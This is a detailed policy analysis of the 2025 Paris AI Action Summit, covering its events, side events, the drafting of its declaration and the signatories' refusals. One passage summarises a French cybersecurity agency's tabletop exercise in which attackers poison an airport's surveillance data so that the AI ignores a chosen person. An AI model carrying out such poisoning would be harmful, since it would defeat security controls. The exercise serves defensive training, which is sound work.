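The prime minister's office reported in PMIndia's *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century* (2025) that the summit "concluded with the adoption of the Leaders’ Statement". The embassy's version of the account omits that sentence. Neither version mentions a vote or any argument over the wording, and there is no sign that Modi moderated a debate or proposed changes to the declaration.

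Modi said that India would be happy to host the next summit, and the embassy reported this as settled. France and India had presumably agreed on it beforehand, although GovAI had asked for a more transparent way of choosing hosts.

### Bargaining outside the plenary

The leaders gave prepared speeches in front of reporters and a mixed audience, so any bargaining over the text had to happen elsewhere, possibly in bilateral talks. The table lists five bilateral talks of which the participants or the press pool gave some account. The White House published its own accounts of two of them, *Vice President JD Vance Meets with President Macron of France* (2025) and *Vice President JD Vance Meets With European Commission President* (2025).

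| Who met | When | Subjects made public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macron and Zhang | Monday | Relations between France and China, French strategic autonomy, global challenges | Xinhua |
| Barrot and Guterres | Tuesday, breakfast | The Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Lebanon, Congo, Ukraine, the AI summit | United Nations |
| Macron and Vance, with their wives | Tuesday, from 1.08 pm | Trade, Ukraine, cooperation on improving AI models | White House |
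| Vance, von der Leyen and Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief | Tuesday, about 3.15 pm | Ukraine and other conflicts, security, trade, American energy | White House |
| Vance and Modi | Tuesday, from 4.27 pm | The previous evening's dinner, while reporters were present | Sanger |

None of these accounts mentions the declaration, but that is weak evidence about what people discussed. Governments choose what to include in such summaries. For example, the European Commission (2025) began its summary of the talks with Vance by referring to the AI summit, which the White House summary did not mention. Washington also had no reason to draw attention to a declaration it was not signing.

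Nobody on the guest list for that meeting, on either side, had a job title to do with technology. The EU brought a trade adviser, several heads of cabinet and a spokesperson. Vance brought his chief of staff, his national security adviser, the head of the Paris embassy and a State Department official for Europe. Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, was not on the list, and she spoke at Station F that day. The delegations look suited to talks about tariffs and Ukraine, although von der Leyen could have raised AI herself.

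Vance openly distinguished between what leaders say in public and in private. After he and the other leader had spoken in front of reporters, he asked the reporters to leave because "we'll have real conversation".

Most of these talks also came too late to negotiate the text. According to the prime minister's office, the leaders adopted the statement at the end of the summit, and all three of Vance's meetings in the table took place after the plenary. A government could still have decided to join after those meetings, but it could not have changed what the others had just endorsed. Vance landed near Paris at 8.52 on Monday morning and was on stage about 26 hours later. Any last attempt to win him over in person would have had to happen at Monday's dinner or in any private talks of which there is no public account.

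Officials are more likely than the leaders to have negotiated the summit's outcomes. On 5 February, Bouverot told French MPs what the leaders would announce, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). She said the final declaration would reflect a consensus on the inclusive development of AI. The leaders would also announce a foundation for AI in the public interest, to support databases and open-source tools, and a coalition for sustainable AI, with an observatory to measure AI's environmental impact. The foundation and the coalition are evidently the two initiatives that Modi welcomed six days later. Von der Leyen also backed the foundation in her speech.

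The leaders thus endorsed projects that France had already prepared. Agence Europe reported on 7 February that the summit was due to produce a joint declaration, ideally backed by as many participating countries as possible, and already quoted its promises that AI would be "accessible to all countries" and "open, inclusive, transparent and reliable". By the time of Macron's dinner, the main open question for him was who would sign. Vance, Modi, Scholz and Trudeau were in the same building that evening, but no public account records whether he asked them if they would.

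## The Business Day at Station F and the side events

On the morning of Tuesday 11 February, while leaders spoke at the Grand Palais, many summit visitors were elsewhere in Paris. Companies and investors met at Station F, in the south-east of the city, and campaigners, researchers and officials had at least 70 side events to choose from that day. Bouverot had told MPs the week before that the Grand Palais could not hold everyone who wanted to come (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025), so the other venues also took some of the overflow.

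### The Business Day

Bpifrance, the state investment bank, organised the Business Day with Station F and two trade associations, France Digitale (for start-ups and their investors) and Numeum (for digital companies). La French Tech, the government's agency for start-ups, supported the organisers and held its own sessions. It said that about a dozen industry associations and about ten international partners would also take part.

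Maya Noël, who runs France Digitale, told French Tech Journal that she wanted less talk about models and more "very concrete stuff" that would encourage companies to use AI. The programme in La French Tech's *Are you ready for Business Day?* fits that description. At 9 am, the winners of "AI for Efficiency", a government competition with more than 500 applicants, were to present projects meant to raise productivity. Six round tables on industry, climate, cybersecurity, finance, health and the workplace would follow in the same room until 5 pm. The speakers came mostly from companies that sell or use AI, such as the bank Crédit Agricole and the drug maker AstraZeneca.

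Start-ups had stands, and the organisers arranged meetings that they hoped would lead to contracts or investment. Some of the large companies based on the campus also opened their offices to visitors. The French hosting company OVHcloud planned a morning of pitches by ten start-ups, and Google and the online bank Qonto offered masterclasses. The day's list of speakers was 17 pages long, according to Varza.

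Robert Marino, the head of the drug discovery company Qubit Pharmaceuticals, said he had come to meet partners and find new business. Raphael Frisch, whose company HawAI.Tech makes planning software for drones, gave much the same reason and was pleased with the crowd. Business France, the state export agency, interviewed both men for its *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). Both were clients of the agency and praised it, so they may have been happier with the event than most attendees.

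Rose (2025), in *French tech seeks more investment and easier rules at Paris AI summit*, found more frustration among the stands. Rudy Lellouche, co-founder of the video company Aive, said that American customers signed contracts much faster than European ones, and that a fifth of his clients were already in the United States. He also found it "really complicated" to work out what help was available to start-ups, even though the officials who provide such help backed the event.

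Guests needed another invitation for the party that evening, which Station F held with the French start-up H, Hugging Face and OpenAI. But Varza offered 50 places, with a password, to anyone who read to the end of her post on the campus's website.

#### How many people came

There seems to be no official attendance count. Maddyness wrote on the eve of the event that the organisers expected over 6,000 people, while France Digitale, one of the organisers, had promised "over 2,000 participants". The only figure from afterwards is 3,000, in *2025 Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris*, a blog post by Digicontacts, a customer service software company. The post gives no source for the number, but its attendance figure for the science conference matches the Institut Polytechnique's, so Digicontacts may have copied both of its figures from official announcements.

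The two forecasts may count different groups of people. France Digitale was advertising a conference for founders, executives and investors, while the higher number could include everyone expected on the campus that day, including exhibitors' staff and party guests. The forecast of 6,000 is not evidence that 6,000 people came. A better guess is 3,000, though it is a weak one. Even 2,000 would have been more than the highest estimate for Monday's forum at the Grand Palais.

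### Business and government in separate buildings

The Business Day overlapped with the entire leaders' plenary. Von der Leyen argued there that Europe could lead by using AI in industry, in a speech that probably began shortly after 11 am. At 11.05, speakers from the shipping company CMA CGM and the steelmaker ArcelorMittal were due to start a discussion at Station F on how industrial companies use AI.

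Macron is the only person known to have spoken at both events. Others attended both, including Véronique Torner, the president of Numeum, who was at the Grand Palais on Monday and at Station F on Tuesday, according to Numeum (2025). Samuel Le Goff, who chairs the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, was invited to both. The teams from the "Convergence IA" challenges were due to take their projects from one building to the other, according to info.gouv.fr. The start-ups Pigment, Dust, Photoroom, Owkin and Pasqal appear on the advance programmes for both days, though they may have sent different people.

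The clash made little difference to the largest AI companies, whose heads could attend the plenary as high-level guests. Some had dined with the leaders the evening before. A founder with 25 employees had no such access to foreign governments on Tuesday, but could meet French and European officials. Thomas Courbe, who ran the economy ministry's department for companies, was due to close the first session. Virkkunen of the European Commission spoke at Station F, and the French labour minister, Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, closed an OpenAI event there about AI and the economy.

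In a survey published the previous December, eight out of ten entrepreneurs said they no longer trusted Macron, and Maddyness expected him to use his tour of Station F to repair the relationship. When he came, executives crowded the main hall to speak with him. One told him, "you also need to bring the entire country on board". In his speech, Macron defended European regulation but warned that if America and China produced all the leading companies, Europe might have the best rules in the world and nothing to regulate. Jules Caron of the data storage company Scality told Rose, "Let's create first, then regulate."

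### The side events and their rules

The counts of side events differ because they cover different periods. The French Foreign Ministry expected more than 100 on 11 February alone, including the Business Day. Bouverot spoke of about a hundred over the whole week, and her examples included the science days and the cultural weekend. CSIS counted around 100 over about ten days. Renaissance Numérique (2025), which ran two side events and sent people to five, reported at least 70 on the Tuesday.

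Outside organisations could apply for official status for their events under the summit's *Charter for the official recognition of Side-Events of the AI Action Summit*. Successful applicants could use the summit's logo but could not expect money or other help from the government. Each event had to address one of the summit's five themes, be free to attend and bring together people from different sectors. Organisers also agreed to promote the summit and its objectives.

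Two other conditions made it very unlikely that a side event would affect the declaration. Side events had to take place on 11 February, although evening events could be held on any day of the week and companies could apply to join the Business Day instead. Hosts also had to send the summit team a paper on their results, but only after the event, when the leaders would already have adopted their text. The papers could still have been useful to India for the next summit, but the charter includes no promise to pass them on.

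#### Democracy and the environment

Ministries and public institutions ran some of the events. The government highlighted two on 11 February, one on AI and democracy at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a leading university, and one on AI's environmental impact at the Ministry for the Ecological Transition. The ENS also advertised a Public AI Congress for people who build AI systems in the public interest. According to the Public AI Network's *Public AI Congress*, participants planned to compare what had worked and look for projects they could share, from computing power to model auditing.

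Both subjects had come up earlier in the week. On 7 February the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an assembly that advises the French government, held debates with the National Digital Council on how citizens could have more say in decisions about AI. It also presented three opinions it had already adopted, on AI in the general interest, on work and on the environment. Chappaz attended, and few of the week's other events gave a minister such developed advice from a public body.

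The magazine Usbek & Rica held a mock trial at the Sorbonne that day on whether AI can save the planet. The programme for the audience, *Y a-t-il une IA pour sauver la planète ?* (2025), introduces the court, witnesses and exhibits. A trial makes speakers face opposing arguments, unlike the five-minute speeches at the Grand Palais.

#### International organisations

International organisations and foreign governments also used the week for their own business. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, held a workshop on Africa's part in governing AI. It planned a signing ceremony before the workshop for its convention on AI, human rights and democracy, according to its *2025 AI Action Summit*. Unlike the Paris declaration, the convention binds the states that ratify it. This made it the strongest legal commitment on offer in Paris that week, though it was offered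 at a side event and governments had negotiated it long before.

Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, spoke at the Finnish embassy about how Europe could depend less on others for AI. The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that brings governments and other groups together, held sessions on Africa, cybersecurity, children and disinformation, according to *The Forum's Program*.

### The cyber-crisis exercise

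On 11 February, the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gave AI and security specialists a simulated emergency to manage at the Campus Cyber, a centre for the security industry. It thought the two groups worked together too little.

The summit's organisers had planned for 250 to 300 people. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, from 70 companies, plus 50 facilitators and observers. This explains why the agency counts 200 participants in that report and 250 in an annex, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*.

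This was a tabletop exercise, with no attack on real computers. ANSSI put people from different professions in each "crisis room" with two facilitators, one an expert in crisis management and the other in AI security. The facilitators revealed the scenario in stages and asked the group what it would do at each one.

In the first part, criminals exploited a flaw in an open-source model designed for office work, and confidential data leaked through a company's AI assistant. In the second, a hostile state had tampered with the data behind an airport's video surveillance. This technique, called poisoning, corrupts the data or the model so that the system makes mistakes the attacker wants, such as ignoring a particular person.

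ANSSI did not consider the second kind of attack very likely. In a statement the day after the exercise, it said that ordinary attacks, such as taking over a user's account, were still the most credible threat to AI systems. It described a similar poisoning attack in a warehouse as particularly complex to carry out. An unlikely attack can still make a good exercise, because participants have no routine for it.

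ANSSI published the lessons in September 2025. Many of them came down to treating an AI system like any other computer system, with strict control of access and regular tests. Others were specific to AI:

- Retraining a compromised model is expensive, so a company may need to switch to another model for a while or adjust only some of its parameters.
- Public security alerts should be written so that data scientists can understand and use them, because they play a key part in developing and deploying AI systems.
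- A company should have a manual procedure ready for every critical task that it gives to AI, and limit the decisions a system can take alone.
- Developers should keep records of a model's reasoning, so that investigators can look for the cause of strange behaviour after an attack.

The last of these is less reliable than it sounds, because a model's written reasoning does not always show what led to its answer. ANSSI stressed that the recommendations summarised the discussions and did not commit anyone. It released the whole exercise in English, including the scenario and instructions for players and facilitators, so that any organisation could repeat it.

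ANSSI based the exercise's scenario on a risk analysis that it had presented during the science days, at the Palaiseau conference on 7 February, with the support of agencies from 19 countries. The exercise could have an effect without being included in the leaders' declaration, because the officials who organised it could act on the results themselves.

### Civil society and the risks of frontier AI

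On Tuesday morning, nearly 100 people met at a Paris law firm to discuss how civil society could have more influence over the governance of AI. Renaissance Numérique ran this official side event with several partners, at the same time as the plenary but in another building. One partner, Connected by Data, had helped coordinate the 2023 open letter against the Bletchley Park summit and had complained that the summit was held behind closed doors.

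Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, presented the results of consultations held with citizens and experts before the summit. Renaissance Numérique summed up what both groups wanted from governments and companies as "constructive vigilance". Sarah Andrew of the campaign group Avaaz described how AI had harmed particular people, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI explained how outside evaluations could help hold large AI companies to account. More than 80 experts had signed a call for three measures to involve civil society in international talks on AI.

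The participants then drew up a "wish list" for better governance. They meant to send it to the press and to the organisers of the next summit, which suggests they had no hope of changing the Paris text.

According to CSIS, some of the meetings on frontier AI covered loss of human control, and Yoshua Bengio was "omnipresent" at the side events. On Tuesday evening he presented the International AI Safety Report at a discussion on testing AI models, which Renaissance Numérique and the think tank Impact AI had organised at another law firm. The speakers considered what evaluators could learn from aviation, nuclear energy and genome editing, where regulators have dealt with complex risks for decades.

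The panel included people who could use Bengio's findings: Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI; Denise Wong, the director of Singapore's AI safety institute; Audrey Plonk of the OECD; and Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI. But the audience heard the findings several hours after the leaders had adopted their declaration.

### The counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde

Some critics held a counter-summit on the afternoon of Monday 10 February at the Théâtre de la Concorde, about 400 metres from the Grand Palais. Éric Sadin, a philosopher who has written about ten books on digital technology, conceived the event and organised it with the journalists' union SNJ. Éric Barbier, a reporter at the regional newspaper *L'Est Républicain*, represented the union. The art newspaper QdA gives the dates as 10 and 11 February, but the announcements mention only the Monday afternoon.

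About twenty speakers were to describe how AI was already affecting their work, according to Nouvel Hay's *Un contre-sommet de l'I.A* (2025). They included teachers, journalists, translators, dubbing artists and makers of animated films. The organisers also announced the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, and the actor Vincent Elbaz. The seven themes were the environment, education, public services, writing, news, images and the voice.

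An alliance of 19 artists' and authors' organisations backed the meeting. In its statement, the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025) accused the official summit of promoting AI uncritically. It objected to the "plundering" of creative works to train models, to insecure work, and to the poorer culture it expected as a result. It also blamed "purely industrial and financial" motives for the spread of algorithms through society.

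The alliance wrote that the counter-summit would "finally" let people from civil society speak. This was not quite fair, since musicians and heads of authors' societies had debated copyright at the national library on Saturday, and the union leader Christy Hoffman spoke at the Grand Palais on the same Monday. But Saturday's opening panel had represented authors mainly through the societies that collect their royalties, and translators or dubbing artists who are losing work to AI may want something other than a better licence fee.

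At the Grand Palais, even the critics mostly discussed how to use AI well, while Sadin and his allies questioned whether people should accept it in so many parts of life at all. Hiatus, a coalition launched on 7 February, took a similar line in its manifesto, *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (2025), and refused to treat the spread of AI as inevitable. A meeting that questioned AI in this way would have been hard to hold as an official side event, since the hosts had to promise to promote the summit's objectives.

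### "An entirely separate summit"

Laura Caroli of CSIS wrote that industry and investors were busy looking for business, while civil society, universities, standards bodies, safety institutes and international organisations "seemed to be having an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". She found these groups very active in making contacts and starting projects, but thought their discussion of safety took place "far from the center stage".

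Several participants valued the side events more highly. Laura Kupe helped run one called "Trustworthy Innovation for a Connected World", where Barbados's technology minister, Marsha Caddle, gave the main speech. Kupe told New America that the event's official status reflected a wider effort at the summit to include countries outside the rich West. In Hub France IA's *Quelle energie a l'AI Action Summit !* (2025), Chadi Hantouche, a partner at the consultancy Wavestone, was pleased that the open format had given researchers, start-ups and large companies real visibility, but admitted that it was difficult to keep up with so many initiatives.

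Nicolás Grossman of the Global Center on AI Governance thought that important side events on ethics and human rights partly made up for the main agenda's lack of attention to those topics. Overall, he still concluded that the summit had missed the chance to deal with the global inequalities that AI makes worse.

These accounts are largely consistent with Caroli's. Kupe and Hantouche praised the contacts and the publicity, and Caroli had already called the side events lively. Her word "entirely" is too strong, since ministers, a prime minister and the head of a safety institute spoke at side events. An official who heard a good argument there could take it back to a ministry. But the hosts had no right to put anything before the plenary, and their results were not due to the summit team until afterwards.

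In March 2025, Chappaz told MPs that France had wanted a very broad summit so that decisions would be taken "with all the stakeholders", according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). The events of 11 February came too late to give their participants a say in those decisions. If campaigners and researchers did share in them, they did so through the contact groups, in which more than 800 people had taken part since the previous summer.

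The day after the summit, about 30 people from civil society met for what the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI & Society Institute called a "recovery brunch". They discussed the week and how to make themselves heard next time.

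## How the Paris declaration was written

Outsiders had their best chance to influence the summit's results in the months before it, while French officials and their partners were deciding what to announce. Public documents from those months show roughly whom France consulted and when other governments saw the declaration's text, but not who wrote it.

### The steering committee and the contact groups

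Bouverot led the preparations with five thematic envoys, each of whom ran one of the contact groups. An international steering committee met five times to give the groups "high-level guidelines", according to the AI Action Summit press kit. In November 2024 the French Foreign Ministry had described a more modest role for the committee, telling its EU partners that Bouverot "regularly updates" it. Members could presumably object to the general direction at such meetings, but they probably did not negotiate the wording.

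The committee included representatives of governments, international organisations, academics, companies and civil society groups. The press kit lists some 40 countries and international institutions as members, while the French Foreign Ministry's summit page gives some 30. For the contact groups, the press kit gives more than 700 participants and the ministry's page more than 800. IEU Monitoring (2025) reproduced a background text from the Élysée, dated 7 February, with the same figures as the press kit.

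Neither source explains the difference. The ministry has updated its page since the summit, so 800 may be a later count. The ministry could also have confused two figures, because Bouverot wrote in the press kit that France had involved more than 700 people in the groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations.

The groups differed a good deal in size. The figures for global governance come from Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, and the rest come from the press kit.

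| Contact group | Envoy | Participants and meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | More than 200 people, who had met three times since June 2024 |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions, researchers and companies |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Drew on the views of more than 150 organisations in 20 countries |
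| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | More than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies, plus the European Commission and international bodies |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier, with Abhishek Singh of India as co-chair | 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, over seven months |

The groups' job was to propose "deliverables", the diplomatic term for what a summit announces at the end. In its November note, France named three that could become the main ones: a global platform to help countries build up their AI capacity, better information and standards for environmentally sustainable AI, and a clearer system of global governance. All three subjects are in the declaration, so its outline existed at least eleven weeks before the leaders met. Some of the note's smaller ideas, such as standards for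 identifying AI-generated content, are not in the declaration.

Nick Moës, the head of The Future Society, told Transformer's *Leaked* that the text's planned observatory on AI's energy use was in line with recommendations from a consultation his organisation had held before the summit. Others may well have proposed the same idea.

Singh and Verdier published an unusually frank account of the governance group. The group mapped the subjects that AI governance should cover, to find gaps and overlaps. It then compiled a review of existing international initiatives from what the organisations involved reported about themselves. The rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify it.

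After seven months, the 29 states had a shared list of topics but no agreed position on the hardest of them. Talks on making countries' standards and policies compatible were "inconclusive". The co-chairs concluded that the world needs to design a system of AI governance, but they admitted that the group had not properly debated the question.

### Who held the pen

Bouverot's team probably drafted the declaration, with some involvement from India, but no public document confirms this. The Élysée labels its French version a translation, so the working language was English.

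The EU's records are the best evidence of how the text developed. On 2 December 2024, the Council of the EU authorised the European Commission to negotiate. National officials in a Council working party then discussed successive drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and could send written comments. Austria sent comments on 31 January, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 4 February the Commission submitted a "final version", which the Council said had been revised to reflect the delegations' feedback.

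EU member states had little time to approve the declaration. The vote opened on 5 February, with replies due by noon the next day, according to the Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials extended the deadline twice, and the vote ended seven hours late. All the governments voted in favour, but in a statement published with the result, Italy reserved its decision on joining the planned platform for public interest AI because there were "not enough details about it". The delay may mean that another government also had doubts, or only that a ministry was slow to reply.

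Part of an earlier draft of the declaration seems to have survived by accident in a set of promises about AI at work. The French Labour Ministry's *Engagement (pledge) en faveur d'une IA digne de confiance* (2025) and its English copy, the Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work*, both quote the declaration's opening in words that are not in the final version. In the quoted version, the signatories act "to close all digital divides", whereas in the final text they act "to bridge digital divides". The final text also omits a list of those for whom AI is a paradigm shift ("governments, industries, firms, economies and cultures").

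A cautious ministry might well have asked to change "close all" to "bridge", because no government can promise to close every divide. But a French editor could equally have made the change while shortening the paragraph.

### The leaked draft and the final text

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, obtained a full draft dated 30 January and published it the week before the summit. Only one number in the main text changed between that draft and the version of 11 February, so the six days of events can have changed little of the text. Even the mistakes are the same, including a passage about learning more "though the creation of network of Observatories".

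The differences, paragraph by paragraph, are as follows:

- **Title:** a new footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI.
- **Paragraph 1, on the summit's purpose:** "XX countries" became "over 100 countries".
- **Paragraph 2, on inclusiveness and help for developing countries:** no change.
- **Paragraph 3, on priorities and actions:** a new footnote names the nine founding members of the public interest AI platform.
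- **Paragraph 4, on global governance:** a new footnote places "multistakeholder dialogues" in line with the World Summit on the Information Society.
- **Paragraph 5, on trust and safety:** no change.
- **Paragraph 6, on coming events:** no change.

The governments also added the list of signatories and removed nothing. Transformer may have dropped some footnotes when it copied the draft, so footnotes that seem new may already have been there. The footnote on civil uses was already in the version that the Council of the European Union sent to delegations on 7 February. The other two were not, so France probably added them in the last four days.

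The footnote on the World Summit on the Information Society looks like a diplomatic gesture, and may have reassured governments that disliked meeting companies and campaigners as equals. At that UN summit, held in two parts in 2003 and 2005, governments agreed that companies and civil society should help govern the internet but kept authority over public policy for themselves.

One sentence in paragraph 4 differs between versions. In the leaked draft and the final version, the signatories "take notes of efforts and discussions" in other international forums. In the EU's version of 7 February, they instead "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". Either negotiators replaced the sentence after 30 January and later restored the original, or two versions were circulating at once. In both cases, the member states had approved a sentence that was not in the text the Union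 endorsed.

Singh and Verdier's group had been doing this kind of mapping. Some governments may not have wanted to endorse work that included an unpublished and unverified review. This is the only sign of possible late bargaining over the main text, and nothing connects it to a lecture, debate or demonstration during the week.

The drafters had also described the summit's discussions before they took place. In the draft of 30 January, they wrote "We have discussed" AI and energy, and that "this discussion has led to" the sharing of knowledge and an observatory. Diplomats often write this way because the text has to be true on the day the leaders adopt it. But there was no sign of a plan to record a different conclusion about energy if a panel at the Grand Palais reached one.

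The comparison shows that the text was nearly finished by 30 January, but governments may have bargained over it before then. EU governments had already discussed two drafts, and the other governments' comments are not public.

### What the signatories agreed to do

The declaration is short, about two pages without the signatures. The signatories list six priorities: access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation. None has a target or a date. The actions that follow are somewhat more definite. The table shows which of the three signs of depth the main actions have.

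| Commitment | How specific | Main wording since 30 January | Follow-up fixed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and incubator for public interest AI | Nine named founders, no budget or timetable | Unchanged | None specific to the platform |
| Observatory on AI's energy impact | Names the International Energy Agency, no timetable | Unchanged | A responsible body, but no report or date |
| Network of observatories on AI and jobs | No members or host | Unchanged | None specific to the network |
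| UN dialogue on AI governance and UN scientific panel | Two definite bodies, which governments had already agreed to create | Unchanged | Left to the UN |
| Information integrity and AI transparency | Signatories will "keep addressing" one and "continue the work" on the other | Unchanged | None |

The platform is the most concrete of the new items, but the other 49 signatory states promised nothing towards it, and the declaration contains no sum of money. According to the Assemblée nationale, Bruno Fuchs, who chaired the French parliament's foreign affairs committee, had mentioned a planned budget of €2.5 billion over five years for the related foundation when Bouverot appeared before MPs on 5 February.

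Separate agreements covered some of the more practical cooperation. The French Ecology Ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) announced a coalition of 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries. France could launch it without needing every signatory of the declaration to agree.

In the last paragraph of the declaration, the governments look forward to four events, including a summit in Kigali and the AI for Good summit in Geneva, "to follow up on our commitments". But each event had its own organisers and agenda, and the governments asked nobody to report on progress. They did not mention the next summit, in India, where a report would have been most natural.

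Bouverot helped continue the discussion in Geneva, where she and Al Mesmar chaired talks on 10 July. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarises those talks. More than ten thousand people from around 170 countries took part, so the Paris signatories could hardly use the meeting to check on one another.

Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reported that the UN dialogue has also begun. This is a follow-up of sorts, but the UN deserves most of the credit for it.

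### The missing thresholds

The declaration's most obvious omission is the work on thresholds for severe risk, which ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready for Paris. The words "threshold" and "frontier" do not appear in it, and "risks" appears only once, in the sentence about information integrity. The signatories commend the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, but do not address whether anyone has kept them.

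Transformer pointed out the gap when it published the leaked draft, and quoted the ministers' promise from Seoul. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". That criticism is slightly too harsh, given the observatories and the line on information integrity, but it is fair about the dangers of frontier models. The governments had several days to add a sentence handing the task to the next summit, but they did not add one.

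Thresholds would have suited the contact group on trust, which included governments and companies. The organisers had written in the press kit that the summit's deliverables would help with "identifying and controlling the serious risks" of malicious use. If the group agreed on any thresholds, the declaration did not include them.

The declaration dropped the work on thresholds altogether, which is a more serious weakness than its vague wording elsewhere because that work was due in Paris. The ministers had called it an "ambition", so no government broke a firm promise. Still, *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is generous in describing the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

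### The American and British refusals

Neither refusal was a complete surprise. Transformer had doubted that the Trump administration would sign a text so concerned with diversity, inclusiveness and sustainability. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told the publication that unless the text changed, signing would not be in Washington's interest and Britain "should strongly consider also declining".

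France released the text on 11 February, revealing that the United States and Britain had not signed. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), a Reuters report in a Pakistani newspaper, was apparently online by 1.34 pm Paris time. Neither government had yet given a reason, and there is no record that either had announced a decision before the leaders met.

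Britain still seemed to be leaving the question open that day. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that Keir Starmer's spokesperson said discussions were continuing and Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The Élysée said more countries might join in the hours after the event. A British spokesperson later said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, a complaint that HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* also recorded. The government also objected that the text left harder questions about national security unanswered.

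Both British criticisms were accurate. On governance, the signatories mainly called for dialogue and repeated what they had agreed at the UN. On security, they said nothing about criminals or hostile states that use AI for cyberattacks, although the footnote about civil uses ruled out only military AI.

These were probably not the only reasons. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was no clearer about who should do what. Bradley's advice suggests that Britain also didn't want to sign without the United States, though nobody in the British government has confirmed this on the record.

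The US government was even slower to explain why it did not sign. According to press reports, American officials objected to the language on multilateral cooperation, inclusiveness and the environment. These objections fit the text better than Vance's complaint about excessive regulation, since the declaration regulates nothing. It does have "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title, and it cites the UN's development goals and a long list of multilateral initiatives.

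There is no public record of France offering to change the disputed passages, all of which were in the draft of 30 January and remained in the final version. France may have made an offer in private that the Americans turned down. By the end of that week, though, removing the passages would have required a new title, a largely new text and another round of approval by the 27 EU states. After the release, the Élysée invited latecomers to join a text that the others had already accepted.

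### Counting the signatures

News reports and official lists give different totals for the signatories, mostly because they count different things. The corrected list on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 entries: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Both "58 countries" and "60 signatories" are therefore correct. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) refers to 60 "actors".

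The confusion began with the first list the Élysée released, which had 73 entries, included Estonia twice and omitted Cambodia. After the states came 15 organisations, among them UN bodies, a university, a consumer group and the company Hugging Face. The corrected version has only states and the two unions. France presumably wanted to show how widely the text was supported, but a company's signature next to China's made it hard to tell who had agreed to what.

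AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed its total to the Élysée. One way to reach 61 is to add Cambodia to the first list, count both of its entries for Estonia and include the two unions. HCAMag's figure of 64 matches the number of entries in the first list up to and including the Council of Europe, the sixth organisation listed.

According to the declaration, participants came from over 100 countries, so more than 40 of those countries did not sign. That number matters more than the exact total of signatories. Some countries may have sent only companies or campaigners, and some governments may have run out of time to get approval at home. The EU's member states, which had decided together the week before, made up 27 of the 58 signatories.

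## Whether the format made the negotiation shallower

CSIS argued that France's decision to "go big" had made consensus "much more difficult". It compared the British summit, capped at 100 people from 30 countries, with the Paris one, which had more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries.

Most of the additional people in Paris, compared with Bletchley Park, were executives, researchers and campaigners, who had no vote on the declaration. The number of governments also grew, from 29 parties at Bletchley Park (28 countries and the EU) to about 100. If the summit's size made the bargaining harder, it was because of the additional governments.

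### The arithmetic of agreement

Any two parties can disagree about a sentence, and *n* parties form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. That makes 406 pairs for 29 parties and 4,950 for 100, so having about three and a half times as many parties creates about 12 times as many possible disagreements.

Unanimity also becomes less likely as the number of parties grows. Suppose, as an illustration, that each party has a 0.98 chance of accepting a given clause, whatever the others do. The chance that all *n* parties accept it is then 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 0.56 for the 29 parties at Bletchley Park and 0.13 for 100 parties in Paris.

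Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the model underestimates the chance of agreement even at small meetings. It gives 29 parties about a 0.3% chance of all accepting ten such clauses, yet 29 parties endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They managed it because officials rewrite a clause that somebody dislikes, often by making it vaguer. The calculation is therefore a better guide to the pressure to weaken a text than to the chance of ending up without one.

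The Paris negotiation was also less unwieldy than these figures suggest. Ministries usually send their comments to the host, which then has to satisfy about a hundred governments rather than settle 4,950 separate disputes. The European Commission also negotiated for the 27 EU states, which approved the text together. Counting them as one party leaves 74 parties, 2,701 pairs and a 0.22 chance that everyone accepts the clause. At Bletchley Park, where six EU countries attended alongside the EU itself, the same adjustment reduces the number of parties from 29 to 23 and raises the chance to 0.63, so the gap between the two summits is still wide.

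### Signing was optional

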